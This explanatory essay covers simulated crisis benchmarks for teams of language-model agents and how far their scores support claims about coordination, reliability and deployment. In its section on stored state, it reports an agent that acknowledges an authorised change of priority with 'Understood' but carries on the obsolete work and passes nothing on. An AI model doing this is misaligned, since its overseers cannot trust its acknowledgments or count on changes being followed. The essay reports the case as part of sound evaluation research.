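# What simulated crisis benchmarks for teams of language-model agents can and cannot show about coordination under stress

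## What these benchmarks are and how a run works

A crisis-operations benchmark is a fixed set of simulated emergencies or operational problems on which researchers run and score teams of language-model agents. The emergency may be a power failure in a Mars base, a wildfire, or a fire at a supplier's plant. The published result is usually a table that compares models or ways of organising the same team. Anyone using such a table has to judge whether the scores reflect coordination or some other ability, what caused the differences between them, and how far the results would hold in a real emergency.

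In this field, an agent is a language model with a role, a memory and the ability to send messages or take actions. An agent team is several agents that work on one task and exchange messages. A scenario is a simulated situation with its own trigger, tasks, limits and required outputs. It opens with a seed prompt, which describes what has happened and what the team must deliver. Researchers often keep the seed prompt the same and change a runtime toggle, which is a setting of the team or the simulator, such as whether shared memory is on. A run is one execution of one scenario under one setting. A simulated constraint is a limit on the team, such as lost communications or scarce power. In some benchmarks the simulator enforces the limit, so a message sent during a blackout never arrives. Others only state the limit in the prompt, so an agent can ignore it.

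*The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* (Malone and Crowston, 1994), a survey that drew on computer science, economics and organisation theory, defined coordination as "managing dependencies between activities". Two activities may need the same scarce resource, one may have to finish before the other can start, or both may have to happen at the same time. If no activity depends on another, there is nothing to coordinate. The definition doesn't specify how people or machines manage a dependency. Three workers who need the same machine can use it in order of arrival, keep to preassigned time slots, let a manager decide, or bid for it. Some of these methods require hardly any talk, so a team that exchanges many messages isn't necessarily well coordinated.

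### One run of Agent Mars

*Agent Mars* (Wang, 2026) describes a simulated Mars base with 93 agents and includes the prompts, settings and result tables, so a reader can follow a run closely. Of the agents, 71 play human roles, from the base commander to a plant pathologist, and 22 control physical assets such as the reactor, the airlock and the rovers. They are organized in seven layers, listed here from top to bottom: governance, mission operations, crew health and welfare, infrastructure, science, data and AI, and equipment. Every asset has a named operator and a backup. For example, the reactor controller answers to the reactor engineer, and the backup is the engineer who dispatches power on the base's microgrid.

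The benchmark has 13 scenarios. Some are emergencies: a pressure leak in the habitat, an infectious outbreak, suspicious network traffic, a dust storm that will cut solar power. Others are closer to ordinary operations, such as the morning planning meeting, a geology traverse, a shortage of 3D-printer filament, or two vehicles requesting overlapping landing slots.

The emergency-response scenario starts with three simultaneous alerts. The microgrid's voltage has sagged, the scrubbers that remove carbon dioxide from the cabin air are under increased load, and a spacesuit controller has reported a brief sensor glitch. The team must stabilise power, verify the life-support margins, rule out a hardware fault in the suit and replan the next few hours of work. Earth is unavailable, and any breach of a safety limit gives authority to stop. The prompt ends with four deliverables: a 30-minute stabilisation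 plan, an incident command structure, a prioritised task list with timers, and criteria for returning to normal operations, with a handoff. Some of this work plausibly involves dependencies in Malone and Crowston's sense, since the scrubbers run on power from the microgrid. Checking the suit sensor may involve none, if one engineer can do it alone.

ChatGPT generates the agents' text. By default, the software picks a leader to suit the type of scenario, and in an emergency it picks the commander. Power, life-support and maintenance engineers work on the diagnosis, medical staff on triage, and logistics and operations staff on the new schedule. Every message passes through a router, a program that holds the list of permitted routes. In strict mode, which is the default, messages travel directly only along the chain of command. If a power engineer requests a forecast from the engineer who runs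 the digital twin (a simulation of the base's energy, water and air), the router forwards the request through operations or command and logs the detour. Cross-layer mode adds a list of approved direct routes, including one from power to the data and AI group.

While the agents write, the software also randomly sets whether each asset's operator is online. If the operator is offline, the backup takes over, and if both are offline, nobody controls the asset. The memory setting determines what information an agent can use when it writes. By default, the agent has the last few turns of conversation, a summary of earlier events and shared notes.

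Under the default settings, the average emergency-response run had 33 messages and lasted just under five minutes. In a run with 33 messages, at most 33 of the 93 agents can have sent one, so the roster size is a poor guide to how many agents worked on the alerts.

A program with fixed rules checks the text that the run produces. It searches the final output and the log for evidence of each of the four deliverables, such as the required sections or fields, and marks each deliverable as satisfied or missing. The failure count is the number of missing deliverables plus the number of logged rule violations and the number of assets that lost both operators. For this scenario it averaged 0.10, or two failures in 20 runs. A composite index combines time, messages, failures and changes of operator.

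No step in this sequence simulates a power grid recovering or collapsing. Wang notes as a limitation that the scenarios leave out continuous physics, sensor noise and the fine timing of coupled systems. A plan that would have saved the base can therefore get the same score as one that would have blacked it out, if both contain the required parts and neither breaks a rule that the log records.

Wang varied the team's organisation with six toggles: message routing, leadership, backup operators, memory, a voting procedure, and a translator between technical vocabularies. Each configuration ran 20 times at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from the model's choice of words.

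### How much world stands behind the text

Benchmarks differ greatly in what happens after an agent acts, which is a convenient way to sort them. Agent Mars belongs mainly with the scripted benchmarks that require written plans, although its simulated world does change in one small way because operators are randomly absent.

Other benchmarks apply stricter standards to written plans. *DisasterBench* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) sets 233 disaster-response tasks and accepts a plan only if every step matches a reference plan. A single model writes each plan, and the "agents" it coordinates are 26 software tools for jobs such as flood prediction and damage assessment. *REALM-Bench* (Geng and Chang, 2025) includes a resource-allocation problem in which four-ton trucks and a one-ton helicopter must bring medicine to two hospitals within six hours and food to three distribution centres by the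 evening. *Can LLM Agents Respond to Disasters?* (Wang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) contains 515 tasks built from 45 actual disasters. Its agents call tools to analyse satellite images and maps of the events, but their choices cannot affect what happens because the disasters are already over.

In a simulator, each action changes a stored state, and the next decision starts from that state. *CREW-Wildfire* (Hyun, Waytowich and Chen, 2025) simulates a fire spreading across a generated landscape. In *NRT-Bench* (2026), a team of five operators runs a reactor plant whose condition updates at every tick of a clock. In the evacuation simulator *Guide Me Out* (Gonella, Menini and Guerini, 2026), an operator sends directions to three civilians, everybody moves at once, and a civilian who runs into a threat counts as a failure, however good the directions were. *Can LLM Agents Solve Collaborative Tasks?*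 (2025) also scores the outcome, by counting victims rescued. A fixed rule rescued 34, while the best language model tested averaged 28.5.

*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) is a resource-allocation example in which four agents each run one company in a supply chain. A fire destroys the supplier's stock and halts its production for three periods. The program blocks any order that exceeds one truckload or that the company cannot pay for, so an agent cannot get around the shortage just by writing a larger order.

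A stored state also lets researchers detect problems that the agents' messages don't reveal. *When the Plan Changes* (Kim, Agichtein and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents repairing a damaged water network when an authorised update changes the priority to delivering bottled water. Agent A receives the update and replies "Understood", but continues the repair and doesn't tell agent B. Agent B, which is cut off from communication, also continues. Both are doing obsolete work, but only A has received the update. If they later finish the delivery, a score based on completion would count the episode as a success, and a score based on acknowledgments would miss A's failure. The testbed therefore keeps separate records of the true objective, each agent's own plan and the receipt of each notice.

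Tests on running software are closer to real incidents because only the fault is artificial. Researchers start a real application, break part of it and leave an agent to find and repair the damage. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) has 90 such problems and *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) has 20 tasks, while *SRE-Marathon* (2026) uses a continuous stream of faults.

A benchmark with a more detailed environment does not necessarily test more teamwork. *SRE-Marathon* puts one agent in charge of a live system, so a good score is evidence about diagnosis and repair rather than teamwork. Agent Mars has far more agents but almost no environment for them to act in.

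### Why researchers simulate crises at all

Real crises are rare and dangerous, and no two are alike. Simulation is easy to justify for a Mars base, since there is no base to test on, and Wang argues that delayed communications, tight margins and strict safety authority make a full hardware test infeasible. Gonella and colleagues make the same point about evacuations, which nobody can stage with real threats and real civilians.

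The other reason to use simulation is comparison. To find out whether a shared memory helps a team, a researcher needs to run the same emergency with and without it, preferably many times, but a real emergency happens only once. Gonella and colleagues prepared 50 starting positions on each of nine maps and played each position twice under every condition. Simulation is also cheap. Amar's whole pilot cost less than a dollar in model provider fees.

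The practice borrows from human training exercises. Backdoors & Breaches is a card game for human cybersecurity teams, in which players have ten turns to uncover four hidden stages of an attack, and dice rolls determine whether each investigation succeeds. Liu (2024), in *Multi-Agent Collaboration in Incident Response with Large Language Models*, had teams of five agents play it 20 times under each of six team structures, for a total of 120 simulated breaches. The teams won between 12 and 14 of the 20 games under each structure.

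Even when researchers start a simulation the same way each time, events can unfold differently. When Amar reran games with identical prompts, settings and customer demand, one measure of how much orders swung at the supplier's end of the chain was 17 times higher in the second run than in the first. Small differences in the early orders had grown along the chain. Researchers therefore need enough runs to learn how a simulated emergency usually ends.

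### Construct validity, internal validity and transfer

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its designers say it measures. Suppose a team of agents lets a simulated fire reach a village. The cause may be poor coordination, or it may be that the model has trouble reading maps, which would also make a single agent fail. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) addresses this problem with a baseline, a simple policy used for comparison, which here is one agent working alone. Performance dropped when agents had to work with others, which is evidence that coordination added difficulty beyond that of the simulated world.

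Internal validity is the degree to which the setting that the researchers changed caused the difference in scores. Amar's first round of games had a problem with internal validity. Three models played in parallel, and 8 of the 288 calls to one of them, GPT-6 Luna, failed because the account had hit a limit of 20 requests a minute. The software treated each failed call as an order of zero units and logged it as a rule violation. Another model, GLM 5.3 Flash, had no failed calls. Anyone comparing the two would have blamed Luna for erratic orders and rule violations that came partly from the account limit. Amar noticed, and the software now counts failed calls separately from decisions.

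Transfer, or external validity, is the degree to which a result from the simulation holds in a deployed system. Kim and colleagues tested a rule under which an agent sends any pending notices before it continues its own work. With the rule, the team completed its mission in all four test settings, while a baseline with other forms of help completed it in one. Each team consisted of one language model and two scripted partners, and the simulator guaranteed that a message, once accepted, would not get lost. A relief team works with human colleagues and radios that can fail, so the rule might help it less, or in a different way. Kim and colleagues write that their results do not establish how reliable frontier models are or whether a team can adapt on its own.

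## Stating the claim the result is meant to support

The first step in judging a result is to write down the claim it should support, because readers can draw very different conclusions from the same result. Suppose a team of agents contains a simulated fire in 12 of 20 runs with shared memory and in 8 of 20 without it. The narrowest claim, a local comparison, is that the team did better with shared memory on the prompts the researchers used. A general comparison is that shared memory helps in crises of this kind, including ones nobody has simulated. A reliability claim is that the team with shared memory can deal with such crises dependably, whether or not it does better than the team without it. A deployment claim is that somebody should put that team to work.

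Each of these claims needs more evidence than the one before. Readers can easily mistake the better team for a reliable one, because a score that beats another looks good. In the example, the better team still let the fire escape in 8 of 20 runs.

Writing the claim down before looking at the evidence also helps. *Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016), a guide for people who test doctors and nurses in simulations, compares this to stating a hypothesis before an experiment. It also points out that calling a test "validated" means only that someone has collected evidence about it. That evidence may be unfavourable or concern a different use.

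### From a score to a decision

The usual way to lay out such an argument comes from educational testing. *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) treats the reasoning from a score to a decision as a chain of inferences. Cook and Hatala list four: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. Each rests on a premise that may be false.

Scoring a performance rests on the premise that the score captures what mattered in it. If a program gives credit for a section headed "command structure", for example, the premise is that plans with that section are better. The premise fails if the grader has a bug or if a useless plan scores well. Such faults are common. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, checked 120 combinations of a benchmark and a possible fault, and found the fault in 34 of them.

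Generalising means extending a result from the scenarios in the test to all the others it could have contained. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give three conditions that are together sufficient for this step: the test items are independent of the model, they are a random sample from one population, and there are enough of them. Independence fails if the model saw the scenarios in training. If the setting that scored higher loses its lead when the fire starts somewhere else, the original scenarios were a poor sample.

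Extrapolating from the simulation to real emergencies assumes that whatever makes a team do well in the simulator also helps outside it. This assumption fails if the simulator leaves out something that decides real outcomes, such as radios that lose messages. Evidence that simulator scores don't predict performance in real incidents would refute it more directly.

The decision link concerns what to do with the score, and it assumes that acting on the score leads to better results than the alternatives. Cook and Hatala use the blood test for prostate-specific antigen to show how this assumption can fail. The test's readings are consistent and correlate strongly with prostate cancer, but doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because it leads to unnecessary biopsies and because treating the cancers it finds often doesn't help the patient. For a team of agents, the alternative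 is usually the people who handle the emergency now. The results also depend on local conditions. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that a provider's evidence of general capability doesn't show whether a customer's workflow preserves the conditions of the test.

Only a deployment claim needs every link in the chain. A local comparison needs just the scoring link, plus enough runs to rule out chance and a fair comparison between the settings. A general comparison also needs the generalisation link, and the extrapolation link if "crises" means real crises. A reliability claim about real crises needs the same links, but they must hold more strictly, because the level of performance has to carry over and not just the ranking of the two settings.

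There is some evidence that rankings carry over to new test data better than scores do. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss ImageNet, a test of image recognition. When other researchers rebuilt its test set by the original procedure, the models did about 11 to 14 per cent worse, but their ranking stayed the same. Other image collections gave a similar pattern. This is a reason to trust a general comparison more than a reliability claim, although a ranking of image classifiers may be more stable than a ranking of ways to organise a team.

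Strong evidence for one link can't make up for a weak link elsewhere. Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow Kane's image of a bridge, which can fail at a single span. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) puts a similar idea in numbers. If an evaluation keeps 70 per cent of the valid signal when researchers generate the tasks, 80 per cent in the simulation and 75 per cent in the grading, it keeps 42 per cent overall (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75). Caban offers this as a heuristic, and it assumes that the losses are independent, so the 42 per cent is only illustrative.

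*Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool for robotic setup* shows how to present a partial argument without overstating it. It concerns a checklist for testing how well surgical staff prepare a surgical robot. Clear yes-or-no items support the scoring link, and agreement between independent raters supports generalisation. Extrapolation has partial support, since trainees worked on a functioning robot and their scores agreed modestly with a test of basic robotic skills. The decision link is the weakest. The evidence justifies using the checklist for feedback during training, but not yet for accreditation.

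Cizek criticizes Kane's approach in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objecting that "validity" covers two incompatible concerns: what a score means and whether a particular use of it is justified. Anyone who accepts this objection has another reason to keep reliability and deployment separate. *The interpretation-use argument* reports that others find the approach too flexible to be practical. Freiesleben and Zezulka's procedure is fairly concrete, though. An evaluator defines the inference, lists the conditions it needs, collects evidence for and against each condition, and then narrows the inference to what the evidence supports.

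### How often benchmark papers make the argument

Many benchmark papers leave much of this work to the reader. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how language-model benchmark papers justify their conclusions. They began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers selected the final 445 and answered a fixed set of questions about each.

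Of the articles, 78.2 per cent defined the ability they set out to measure, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested. Just over half (53.4 per cent) gave evidence that the benchmark measured the intended ability. Only 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so most did not check whether even a local comparison could be due to chance. Fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks, and 31.2 per cent compared their results with a more realistic setting, the kind of evidence needed for extrapolation.

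The reviewers' answers involved some judgement. When two people independently reviewed 46 of the articles, their chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect. The sample ends in 2024, before Agent Mars and most other crisis-operations benchmarks appeared. The review therefore shows what was normal in the field and can't be used to mark down any particular crisis benchmark.

Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the parts of a composite ability separately. For a team in a power emergency, that could mean separate scores for what the model knows about microgrids, how well it follows formatting instructions, and whether the agents pass on what they learn.

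*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) tried to get closer to a numerical measure of construct validity, which would be more convenient than an argument. It used the scores of 4,395 language models on 19 sets of reasoning questions. Standard factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden abilities that could explain many scores, found one dominant factor in these data. That factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variation the question sets shared, and it partly tracked model size. Kearns therefore built a statistical model in which size influences five underlying abilities, the abilities influence the scores, and each question set has its own measurement error.

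If the estimated abilities are real, they should help predict scores on a test left out of the analysis. Kearns compared the new method with an existing one that had no separate term for measurement error. The new method predicted scores more accurately on 12 of the 19 held-out tests, and its average error was 1.16 against 1.47, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). The method also needs far more data than a crisis benchmark usually has. Agent Mars, for example, compares a handful of settings on 13 scenarios with one family of models. Even with thousands of teams, the analysis would only relate test scores to each other, and applying the results to real emergencies would need separate evidence.

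### Do failures transfer better than successes?

Someone who has only simulation results might still hope to use a failure to rule a team out. Simulations usually leave out difficulties such as noisy sensors, tired colleagues and broken equipment, so a team that fails without them seems unfit for a real crisis. On this view, a success shows much less and can't qualify the team, because the missing difficulties might have defeated it.

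The half about successes is well supported. Caban cites a study of ten popular agent benchmarks in which agents that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the airline-booking tasks. Inaction evidently counted as the right answer on some tasks, so passing them required no skill. Running a do-nothing agent is an easy way to find such tasks.

The half about failures holds only if the simulation is easier than reality in every respect that matters, a premise that often goes unstated. But simulations also add difficulties of their own. An agent may have to use a clumsy command format or work within a message limit that no real team would face, or the simulator may have a bug, as when Amar's software recorded failed calls as orders of zero units.

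*Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) describes three such failures in tests of research agents. In one, the prompt gave the model too little help tracking options it had already rejected. In another, the model correctly refused a request but didn't use the words the grading program checked for. In the third, the model made a correct diagnosis but left out the section headings the grader required. The final score recorded all three simply as failures, and the researchers found the causes only by reading the full runs. The missing headings are especially relevant to benchmarks like Agent Mars, which check written plans for required sections.

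Output limits can have the same effect. In *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, Yang and Hou (2026) limited models to 2,048 tokens (word fragments) per response on mathematics problems. Of 450 responses from Qwen models, 49 broke off before reaching a final answer, as did 5 of 300 from DeepSeek models. When they raised the limit to 8,192 tokens for the same DeepSeek models and problems, no responses broke off. An ordinary accuracy score would have counted the unfinished responses as wrong.

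Researchers can address this objection by sorting the failures by cause and repeating the doubtful runs with the suspected obstacle removed. They can raise the limit, repair the command format or accept equivalent wording. They can also test whether a scripted solution or a person can succeed through the same interface. If neither can, the failure is weak evidence about the agents. In the rescue simulation described earlier, a fixed rule saved more victims than the best language model, so a better result was possible in the simulated world. But unless the rule used the same text interface, the comparison doesn't show whether that interface limited the model.

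Sorting failures by cause can show that most of them are errors of reasoning rather than formatting. *ArgGYM* (2026), a test of reasoning with rules that have exceptions, found that wrong judgements accounted for 82.6 per cent of failures. Only six answers failed because of layout alone. In another 10.4 per cent of failures, the answer was unreadable, cut off or missing an answer section, and the analysis did not determine why.

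Freiesleben and Zezulka examine a similar problem outside AI safety, in a contest where 160 statistical models all did poorly at predicting how teenagers' lives would turn out. They conclude only that predictions from the data typically available will probably be poor. The broader claim that such outcomes are unpredictable would need more support, because the data covered only 4,242 families, and interviews with some of them turned up influences that the survey had missed, such as a strong social network outside the family.

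The asymmetry therefore holds only for failures that have survived this kind of check. A checked failure on a task that the real job also requires is good evidence against deploying that team as it stands. It doesn't show that every team of agents would fail, and it becomes weaker evidence as models change. The asymmetry also doesn't help with comparisons. If one setting produces fewer failures than another in a simulation, the difference still needs the generalisation and extrapolation links before it supports a conclusion about real crises.

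### One sentence about cross-layer routing

Summarizing the Agent Mars results, Wang writes, "Curated cross-layer routing reduces time and often reduces messages in coordination-heavy scenarios". Readers could take this claim in any of the four ways. The scenarios Wang names as coordination-heavy are daily operations, the science traverse and a spacewalk through a communications blackout. In the same sentence, Wang adds that routing made little difference in the emergency-response scenario.

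| Claim | What it would mean here | Does the design address it? |
|---|---|---|
| Local comparison | Teams finished sooner with cross-layer routing on the three named prompts | Yes |
| General comparison | Cross-layer routing saves time in coordination-heavy crises on a Mars base | In part |
| Reliability | A team with cross-layer routing handles such crises dependably | No |
| Deployment | A Mars base should let its agents use these direct routes | No |

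The design suits the local comparison well. Wang kept each prompt fixed, changed the routing while holding the leadership setting constant, and ran each configuration 20 times.

For the general comparison, the 13 scenarios provide some variety, but each has only one prompt. To apply the finding to a new crisis, a reader must also be able to tell in advance whether the crisis is "coordination-heavy". The number of messages can't be the criterion, because the science traverse needed only 7 under strict routing and gained a great deal, while the emergency response needed 33 and gained almost nothing. Wang suggests that emergency messages already pass through command and operations, so the direct routes have little to shorten. This explanation is plausible and could be tested on new scenarios, but it also means that a reader can't assume the finding covers emergencies in general. In the dust-storm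 scenario, cross-layer routing with the default leadership setting was slightly slower, so even which routing is faster varies across the benchmark.

According to the paper's abstract, the gains come "without sacrificing reliability". In the three named scenarios, the average number of failures hardly changed when the routing changed, which supports the phrase as a comparison within the simulation. A stronger reliability claim would need a stated standard, such as the share of emergencies in which the crew stays safe, and a simulation in which the base can be lost.

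Wang presents Agent Mars as a testbed and does not claim that it is ready to run a base. One limitation in the paper is that Wang selected the approved direct routes by hand rather than deriving them from a formal hazard analysis. A base commander would need that analysis to know which messages can safely bypass the chain of command.

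## Checking that the scenario needs a team

A difference between two teams' scores is evidence about coordination only if the scenario gives the agents something to coordinate. In Agent Mars's emergency-response scenario, one language model could write all four deliverables. If its documents passed the same checks as the team's, the scenario would mostly test competent writing.

A scenario calls for coordination when the information, skills or authority needed for the job are divided among agents, so that what one agent does changes what another can do. The scenario's rules usually show how the designers divided them, but finding out whether the division matters requires baselines.

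### What the agents don't share

In Agent Mars, Wang divides authority clearly, through the named operators and the chain of command. The division of skills is weaker because ChatGPT writes the text for every role. A role description may direct the model's attention, but it doesn't remove any of the model's knowledge, so the agent playing the plant pathologist can draw on the same knowledge of microgrids as the one playing the power engineer.

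Hyun and colleagues built CREW-Wildfire so that the simulator enforces the division of skills, and changing an agent's prompt can't give it new abilities. Drones can spot a distant fire but can't put it out, bulldozers can clear a firebreak but can't rescue anyone, and helicopters need firefighters to help them rescue civilians.

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proves that messages can't add information about the right answer unless the agents' private evidence does. Let Y be the answer, S the material that every agent receives, and X₁ to Xₖ the pieces of private evidence, each given to only one agent. Mutual information, I, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If I(Y; X₁, …, Xₖ | S) = 0, the private evidence reveals nothing about Y beyond what S does, and neither can any transcript of the agents' discussion. This is because an agent composes each message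 from its own evidence, earlier messages and chance, none of which can add information about Y beyond what is in S.

If every agent starts with only the same seed prompt, discussion can't bring in facts that one of them lacked. Discussion may still help, because a model rarely works out everything it could from a prompt on its first attempt. But a single agent could use the same extra computation to think for longer or try again.

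The condition applies to the agents' private information taken together. Suppose each of three agents sees one coin toss, and the answer is whether the number of heads is odd. Two agents who pool their tosses can still only guess the answer, but all three together can work it out. A designer who checks the agents only in pairs would wrongly conclude that their private information is useless.

Dividing the information doesn't guarantee that agents will share it. Psychologists study this with "hidden profile" puzzles, in which the facts everyone knows favour the wrong candidate and only the pooled private facts point to the right one. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave 200 such puzzles to teams of five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. Each agent saw the four shared criteria and two of the six private ones. After three rounds of discussion, the teams chose the right candidate in 18.2 per cent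 of the puzzles, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among the four candidates. One agent with all the evidence was right in 92.5 per cent and used 777 tokens per puzzle, compared with the team's 23,604. All five agents mentioned all their private criteria in only 6 per cent of the puzzles.

Stronger models have had mixed results. In a hidden profile task from *CollabSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), every GPT-5.5 agent ended up voting for the right candidate and every Claude 4.6 Sonnet agent for a wrong one. All the accuracy scores for this task are multiples of a third, so each probably rests on very few votes.

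The puzzle can still test coordination even though a single agent with all the evidence scored 92.5 per cent. That score shows that this model can usually solve the puzzle when it has all the facts, so the team must have lost most of its accuracy in sharing and combining them. It also means that a single agent is the better choice when it can receive all the evidence. A tie between the team and the single agent would be harder to interpret, because the team might have coordinated perfectly or had nothing to coordinate. Running the team again with messages switched off helps to distinguish these cases, because the score will stay the same if the agents didn't need to talk to each other.

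### One agent, a fixed script, and no action

A comparison with a single agent is fair only if that agent can use as many tokens as the team. Five agents that talk for three rounds make 15 calls to the model, and each call after the first round also includes the other agents' messages. A single model can improve its accuracy without communication by answering several times and taking a majority vote. A team may therefore beat a single answer because it made more attempts.

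Sajjadi Mohammadabadi works out how many attempts the single model should get. For K agents and T rounds, in which each agent reads only the previous round's messages, the number is

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r,

where r is the share of an attempt's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. With five agents, three rounds and r = 0.2, this comes to 23 attempts. In an experiment on 250 exam questions that every agent could read in full, the team scored 56.7 per cent. A vote over 16 independent answers scored 58.1 per cent and used fewer tokens, though the gap is small enough to be chance.

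The choice of baseline has also affected published results. *PACE* includes an audit of nine studies, five of which compared teams both with a single answer and with several sampled answers from one model. The team beat the single answer in 123 comparisons. In 53 of these, it did not beat the sampled answers, although only 15 of those 53 leads over the single answer were distinguishable from noise. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits of multi-agent methods, so these figures don't show how often team advantages disappear across the field.

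*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for questions whose answers require several linked facts. With equal budgets for reasoning tokens, single agents matched or beat teams across three model families. One agent could work on these problems alone. A team could do better in a crisis where a radio blackout prevents any one agent from gathering all the facts, so the benchmark has to include the same comparison between teams and single agents.

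A scripted policy follows fixed rules and uses no language model, so its result shows that at least that score is possible in the simulated world without reasoning. For a benchmark that grades documents, the equivalent would be a template with every required heading and some stock phrases underneath. If the template passed, the checker would be rewarding layout. Wang's six toggles all compare one form of team with another, so they can't show how a template or a lone agent would do on the emergency-response scenario.

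The easiest baseline to run is a team that does nothing. Some simulated emergencies end tolerably well without help, and a clumsy intervention can make them worse.

### When doing nothing beat the firefighters

Hyun and colleagues included a do-nothing baseline in CREW-Wildfire, a benchmark with 12 levels, some of which come in a small and a large version. The maps are generated, and slope, wind, vegetation and moisture affect how the fire spreads. The easier levels involve cutting marked trees, scouting for a fire, moving firefighters by helicopter or bringing civilians to safety. In the harder levels the team has to suppress a fire, and the last level combines suppression with rescue.

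Four team designs from earlier research played every level, all with GPT-4o as the model:

- CAMON has a leader who sees the whole team's observations and assigns tasks. Leadership passes to whichever agent last consulted the leader.
- COELA has no leader. Each agent drafts a message and then decides whether to send it or act.
- Embodied also has no leader, and alternates rounds of messages with rounds of action.
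- HMAS-2 has a central planner that proposes everybody's actions and revises them after feedback from the agents.

The researchers ran each level with 3 to 10 random seeds, for 410 runs in total. The table gives average scores for some of the levels.

| Level | Team | Best team score | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut Trees: Sparse (small) | 3 firefighters | 18.00 of 18 (CAMON) | 0 |
| Transport Firefighters (small) | 6 firefighters, 1 helicopter | 6.00 of 6 (CAMON) | 0 |
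| Rescue Civilians: Known Location (large) | 3 firefighters | 4.33 of 9 (Embodied) | 0 |
| Search and Rescue | 5 firefighters, 2 drones | 0 of 5 (all four) | 0 |
| Extinguish | 8 firefighters | −593.33 (CAMON) | −519.67 |
| Contain | 5 firefighters, 1 bulldozer | −736.67 (CAMON) | −660.67 |
| Locate and Suppress | 5 firefighters, 1 bulldozer, 2 drones | −1,062.67 (all four) | −1,062.67 |
| Full Environment | 10 firefighters, 1 bulldozer, 2 drones, 2 helicopters | −5,516.00 (COELA) | −5,502.67 |

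The transport level is good evidence that the agents could manage a simple dependency, since the firefighters had too far to walk and needed the helicopter. Tree-cutting needs less teamwork because one firefighter with enough time could cut every tree. The main problem is avoiding duplicate work, which the leaderless teams failed to do on the large map when several agents went for the same tree.

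In Extinguish, the best team scored 74 points worse than taking no action. A team loses a point for every tree destroyed and 20 for every agent lost, so the loss of four firefighters would account for the whole gap. Hyun and colleagues attribute the poor results to lost agents. Whether the teams also saved some trees can't be determined from the total score without a separate count of trees destroyed.

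The four teams tied in Locate and Suppress for a different reason, which is probably that they never affected the fire. Their scores all matched the do-nothing baseline to two decimal places, in both the average and the spread. They had to find the fire first, and no team's drones managed that on the large scouting map either. The tie may therefore reflect poor searching by individual drones, and it gives no basis for ranking the four designs on coordination.

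Hyun and colleagues also report scores for behaviours such as observation sharing and plan adaptation. Each is the team's average score over all the levels that supposedly require the behaviour, so a team that can't find the fire also gets a low score for plan adaptation. In the fire-suppression levels, a team scores zero if it does nothing and also loses every agent. By that formula, a team that stands still in Locate and Suppress earns about 0.18 out of 1 towards its behaviour scores.

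The study includes neither a scripted firefighter nor a single agent that controls every unit. HMAS-2 is close to a single-agent baseline because its planner sees the whole team's state, and removing the agents' feedback would make it one.

These scores come from GPT-4o, which is several generations old, so they don't show what a current model would do. Hyun and colleagues left other models to future work, and no rerun with a newer model seems to have appeared. *AI4Fire* (2026), a survey of fire-related tests for language models, lists CREW-Wildfire with four configurations from a single model family. The lesson about baselines still holds, because without the last column of the table a reader would probably mistake −593.33 for a partial success.

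### Scoring coordination apart from basic competence

A team can also fail because its members are bad at the underlying job. ALEM, the benchmark introduced in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, addresses this by scoring task skill and coordination separately. Three agents, a forager, a miner and a warrior, try to survive in a generated world by gathering materials, making tools and fighting monsters. Many achievements can be earned by one agent alone and count towards a base score. Others count towards a coordination score, such as those that require two agents to strike the same rock in the same step, or one agent to finish within a time limit a job that another started.

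The difficulty setting changes how hard the joint tasks are but not how many there are. On Hard, an agent that attempts another specialist's work succeeds only 10 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent on Easy, and the time limits for handovers are much shorter. The table shows scores on Hard as percentages of the maximum in each category.

| Team | Base | Coordination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
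| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8 | 17.5 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8 | 4.2 | 8.6 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 5.9 | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| Average of 13 language models | 5.6 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| Agents trained for a billion steps | 13.6 | 17.6 | 15.3 |
| Scripted policy that sees everything | 7.3 | 17.0 | 11.4 |
| Human team (one session) | 24.4 | 18.9 | 22.1 |

GPT-5.4 has a higher total score than the much smaller Gemma model, but Gemma's coordination score is more than twice as high. If the benchmark published only totals, readers interested in teamwork would choose the wrong model.

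The human team was three of the researchers, who shared a keyboard and could talk freely. They played once on Easy and once on Hard. On Hard they stopped after 455 of the 10,000 possible steps. Nobody had died, and their total score was well above every AI team's. Most of their lead came from the base tasks, and they were only slightly ahead of Gemini in coordination. One short session by the game's designers is a weak estimate of human ability, but it shows that higher scores are possible.

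The researchers checked in several ways that the world requires teamwork. When they switched off messages on Hard, Gemini's coordination score fell from 17.5 to 5.3, while its base score fell only from 13.8 to 11.6. They also used reinforcement learning to train agents in versions of the world that involved increasing amounts of teamwork. As the teamwork increased, information about teammates became more useful for predicting an agent's actions. The measure of this usefulness rose from 0.31 when the agents only shared a world to 0.61 in the full game.

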